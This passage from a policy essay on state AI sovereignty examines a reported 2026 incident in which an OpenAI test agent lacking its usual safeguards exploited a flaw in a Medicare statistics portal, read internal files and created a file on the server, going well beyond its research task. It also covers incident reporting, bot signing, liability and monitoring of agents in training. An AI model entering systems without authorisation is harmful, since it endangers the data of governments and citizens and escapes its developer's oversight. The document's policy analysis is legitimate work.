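In a country of one million people, $100 million of infrastructure would cost $100 per person. A $2 billion frontier model would cost $2,000 per person, and the country would soon need another. Even the infrastructure is a recurring expense, because AI hardware becomes outdated quickly.

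Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments have at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, and one open-weight fallback, and that they regularly test switching between them. They want governments to store the weights themselves, since a download site can close as easily as a hosted service. This is a practical concern because the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. Governments also need the hardware to run the weights. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to serve Kimi K3. A smaller model would be a more realistic fallback for a single ministry. A tax authority, for example, probably doesn't need a frontier model to compare a claim with a ledger.

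A country can't become fully independent, however much it spends. The chips would still come from abroad, although chips already installed, unlike a hosted model, keep working if exports stop. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, which found that about 70% of the national AI projects it tracks involve a foreign partner, usually an American one. Singh and Sengupta (2025) warn in *Sovereign AI* that updates and links to outside services can gradually bring dependence back into a system that began as domestic.

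Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consultancy Accenture, treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. In their model, a government chooses its openness to foreign technology, *O*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The benefits are *g* ln(1 + *kO*), so each further step adds less, and the exposure is *pO*. If α is the weight on sovereignty and λ the government's sensitivity to risk, the best choice between the two extremes is

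```
O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k
```

Suppose the first term is 1 and 1/*k* is 0.2, so the best openness is 0.8. If the June directive leads the government to judge exposure twice as harmful as it had thought, *p* doubles and the best openness falls to 0.3. Nobody has good values for these quantities, so a government can't use the formula to set a budget. But the formula shows why a state may reasonably respond to one withdrawal by substantially reducing its dependence without ending it.

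The United Kingdom, which has far more money than most states, has made a similar choice. It is spending 2 billion pounds on public computing, backing domestic companies and testing models through its AI Security Institute. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. British users still lost access in June like everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining exposure must be addressed mainly through diplomacy, and suggest that dependent states negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies.

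A small state has reason to spend first on its own keys, rules, gateway and logs. They cost little compared with a data centre, and a spare model would not be safe to use without them. A shared regional data centre could come next, with each government keeping its own keys. The other governments would then depend on the host country, so they would need an agreement about what happens if it wants the machines for itself.

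## What can a state do about agents it never authorised?

A gateway governs only the agents that have to go through it. The tax authority can keep every payment credential away from its own refund agent, but it has no such control over an agent that a stranger runs in another country. That agent reaches the state as any member of the public would, usually through a website. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme.

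### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government documents to reconstruct what happened next. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then tried Medicare's statistics portal. OpenAI later said in an email that the portal's server had a flaw that let visitors give it instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

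| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, between 4 and 5 am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Services Australia notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | 88 |
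| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

Other accounts give slightly different dates. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the access on 18 June and the discovery on 11 August. Early on 19 June in Canberra it was still 18 June in the United States, which explains the first difference and perhaps the second. The number of affected sites is less clear. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics, gives three. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the *Guardian* counted the Services Australia data and three other systems. By the October hearing the figure was at least five, according to Information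 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Some of these reports may count sites that the agent only tried to enter, and others may include later discoveries.

A more important disagreement concerns passwords and keys. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts the claim about credentials. If the agent did read working credentials, somebody would need to establish what they gave access to and whether anyone had used them since. The government has said that the agent got no personal details, but that doesn't settle whether it read credentials.

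Australia seems to have been able to establish little by itself. Services Australia confirmed the flaw within five days of OpenAI's email, but the flaw shows only that someone could have got in. At the hearing, OpenAI agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without its email. The public account of what the agent read and what it left alone therefore appears to depend heavily on OpenAI's own records. An outside check would need records that OpenAI doesn't hold, such as complete server logs from June.

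Publications since October have not filled this gap. On 10 November, the government released 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies, but not the findings behind them. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that the findings were withheld for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, said the unpublished report shows that Australia has "really good cybersecurity protections in place". That is hard to reconcile with a government agency learning of the breach from an email 83 days later. The nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament on 23 November mostly concern who told whom, and when.

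In July, OpenAI agents also compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* by the law firm Sparke Helmore. By late October, Australia's cyber security agency was listing "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing" among new threats, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*.

### Securing the state's own systems

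A state has the most control over its own servers, where access controls apply to every visitor. A tax authority's portal, for example, can require fresh proof of identity before changing a taxpayer's bank account number, send a notice to the phone number already on file, and hold payments to the new account for a few days. The authority can do this without knowing whether the taxpayer, a thief or somebody's AI agent requested the change.

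Rules like these wouldn't have stopped the OpenAI agent, because it used a flaw that let it avoid them. Only finding and repairing the flaw would have stopped it. Australia's Department of Home Affairs has issued a mandatory advisory telling government bodies to fix basic security problems like this before they buy advanced AI for defence. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* adds that agencies already had to meet a patching standard, and that the national auditor had found some of them falling short.

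There is also less time to comply. The advisory says AI is cutting the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation from days to hours. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) carried a similar warning from Australia and its closest intelligence partners on 22 June, three days after the OpenAI agent entered the portal.

An agency can limit the damage from flaws it hasn't found by keeping little of value behind a public website. The Medicare portal held aggregate statistics and no individual health or financial records, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. This probably did more to protect patients than any restraint by the agent. A tax portal can't leave out individual records, because taxpayers need to see their own files there. But the tax authority could still keep the portal and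 the payment system on separate machines, so that a flaw in one doesn't give access to the other.

### Signed identification on the open web

A website usually learns what is visiting it from a line of text that the visitor's software supplies. Any program can write "OpenAI" there, or the name of an ordinary browser. A digital signature is harder to fake. Web Bot Auth, a method developed at the internet standards body IETF, works roughly like this:

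1. The company that runs an agent publishes a public key at an address on its own website.
2. The agent's software signs each web request with the matching private key. The signature covers the site it is meant for and an expiry time, so nobody can copy it and use it elsewhere or much later.
3. The receiving site fetches the public key, verifies the signature and applies its own rule. The tax portal might let a signed agent read public guidance but not change an account number.

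The signature identifies only the company, so the portal would still need a mandate showing whom the agent is acting for and what it may do.

Signing is voluntary, so an operator who doesn't want their agent recognised can leave the signature off. A public website can't refuse every unsigned visitor without shutting out the public, because people's browsers don't sign their requests. A state can reward signing, for example by giving signed agents faster access to public data, but this attracts only operators who were already willing to be identified.

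Signing would still have helped with an accident like the one in June. If OpenAI had signed all traffic leaving its test environment, the portal would still have let the agent in, but the server's log would have contained OpenAI's name. Services Australia could have called the company that week, if somebody was reading the log. A government could require developers to sign this traffic if their agents can reach the internet during tests. That rule would be much easier to follow than one requiring every agent in the world to identify itself.

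### A duty to report

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify a victim, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both said they would welcome a law requiring notification.

The Medicare case shows what such a law could achieve. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the incident and another 29 to report it, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts". A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut 26 days from the total, but it wouldn't have shortened the first 54. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review covering billions of test and training runs. A company that never carried out such a review would have had nothing to report, so a reporting duty needs a monitoring duty alongside it to avoid rewarding companies for not looking.

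The government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay, from OpenAI's email to the news reaching the prime minister's office. OpenAI chose a poor address, but Services Australia then took almost 36 hours to open the message. A reporting law would need a staffed office to receive the reports.

The recommendation is that the Australian government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour. This is more cautious than the headlines in November that Australia would make reporting mandatory. "Misaligned behaviour" would need a definition, because it could cover anything from a break-in to an agent ignoring an instruction in a harmless test. Ministers plan to introduce a bill in 2027. Albanese also said that national AI standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how companies must notify the government, but HeadTopics found no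 indication of the deadline companies would face.

Another recommendation is that the government explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Under Australian cyber security law, those protections restrict what the government may do with information a company gives it about an attack, but they don't excuse the company from liability. This seems a sensible compromise, since a company that expects its report to be the main evidence against it in a prosecution will consult its lawyers before warning anyone.

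American state law would probably not have helped Australia. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. But its definition of such incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and copying files from a statistics portal doesn't obviously qualify. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. A report under either law would go to an American state, with no assurance that the state would pass it on to the Australian government.

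### Did anyone commit a crime?

Australian law prohibits breaking into computers, and Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether somebody had broken the law. HeadTopics reported that the agent got in "without breaking any current law", which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows. It also reported that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese did not answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because its conduct was lawful.

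A prosecution would have been difficult. Under section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a person commits an offence by intentionally causing access to restricted data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. An AI agent is not a person in law. The OpenAI staff who started the test had asked for research on medical spending, and the company says that its models "took actions we did not intend". The Code can also attribute intention to a company whose managers permitted an offence or whose culture tolerated it, but proving that would require internal documents, which the police were not seeking.

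To close this gap, the rapid review suggests a new offence, which a company could commit if a model it had developed behaved harmfully and the company had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop this. A prosecutor would no longer have to prove that anyone at the company wanted the break-in. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, argued that nobody should be able to claim they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has used the same idea since 2024 against companies whose associates bribe foreign officials.

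Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He has a point about fines, since California's law allows at most one million dollars for a single violation, a very small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. However, the review's proposal applies to the company, so it would not by itself expose executives to prison.

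Most cases would depend on whether the developer took "reasonable steps", and nobody has settled what that requires. Many security engineers would say OpenAI acted unreasonably in June when it let a model without the usual safeguards use the open internet, but a court would want a standard to compare its conduct with. The offence also fits open-weight models badly. If a stranger removes a model's safeguards and sends it to attack a portal, the developer is responsible for developing the model but may have had no means of seeing or stopping the attack.

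The review asks departments only to consider these options. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident, the *Guardian* reported.

### Containing tests and letting outsiders in

It would be better to keep such an agent inside its test environment, but only the developer can do that. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the October hearing that the company now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales of another intrusion within 48 hours. That is a great improvement on 83 days, but the monitoring didn't stop an agent from getting into a government system again.

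Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government site. Outsiders cannot verify this, just as they cannot verify OpenAI's assurances about patient records. Parliament's committee on AI therefore wrote to Albanese on 12 October, recommending that independent experts work inside the leading companies and report safety findings and incidents. The committee also wanted Australia to let companies train models there only if Australian security agencies could examine new models early, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). A company could avoid this condition by training its models elsewhere.

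The government's plan in November was broader. It is considering six obligations on AI companies:

- keep up security controls throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- publish their safety and security frameworks
- adapt when standards change.

A new regulator would enforce them, and the country's AI Safety Institute would evaluate the models. The first of the six is the most relevant here because it would cover a model still in testing, before any customer or deployer is involved.

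Evaluation requires people with the right skills. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked the government to set capability requirements for those who test models and investigate incidents. The society would benefit from such requirements, but its concern is fair because an inspector who can't follow a training log must rely on the company's explanation. The 2025 versions of two California bills took different approaches. SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors. A register would help people identify auditors, but it wouldn't show whether an auditor had seen the relevant logs.

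The White House accord of September 2026 is a voluntary alternative. A voluntary promise can take effect sooner than a statute, and a company may keep it to protect its reputation. But nobody can fine a company for abandoning the promise, and the promise gives a foreign government no right to information when an agent has entered its website.

### Three countries

Suppose a developer in the United States tests an agent on rented servers in Finland, and the agent breaks into a tax portal in Portugal. Each country controls a different part of the problem:

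| Country | What its authorities can do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal, which has the portal | Repair the flaw, block the traffic, open a criminal case | The developer's logs and staff |
| Finland, which has the rented servers | Order the hosting company to preserve data or disconnect the agent | Knowledge of why the agent acted |
| United States, which has the developer | Question staff, inspect the company, order it to stop | A domestic victim, and perhaps a reason to hurry |

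Portugal's law may well apply. Many countries' computer-crime laws, including Australia's, cover acts abroad that have effects at home. Obtaining evidence is harder. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Australia and the United States have both joined, requires its members to keep a contact point open day and night and to preserve data quickly at each other's request. It is the most useful cooperation that already exists, but its members use it for criminal investigations, and Australia's police had not opened one. Any log that a hosting company kept for only 30 days would also have been deleted almost two months before Services Australia heard of the breach.

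A new "failure to prevent" offence could also be hard to enforce abroad. Countries usually extradite a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both of them, and the other country may have no equivalent offence. A regulator can enforce a fine without extradition if the company has customers or assets in its jurisdiction. OpenAI does business in Australia and sent an executive to apologise there, so an Australian regulator would have some leverage over it, but almost none over a developer that sells nothing in the country.

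Even a regulator with this power might hesitate to use it. A government that runs its own services on a developer's models can't easily expel that developer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Washington had already criticised Australia over its rules for technology companies.

Cooperation specific to AI agents is mostly advice so far. The six-agency guidance and the June statement from Australia's intelligence partners advise organisations on protecting themselves, but neither obliges one government to warn another that a developer's agent has entered its systems. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that 22 countries called for global oversight of AI on 21 September, two days before Albanese, in New York, announced the Medicare breach, but such a call creates no duties. A modest first agreement could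 require each government to pass on a developer's incident report to the affected country within a day, through a contact point that is also staffed at weekends.

That would work for companies that monitor their agents and are willing to report, but not for a thief who downloads an open-weight model, runs it on a rented server and uses it to change account numbers on the tax portal. The thief won't sign requests, file reports or admit auditors, and police may never identify them. Either the portal's own checks then have to stop the change, or the authority's payment rules have to stop the 1,840 euros.
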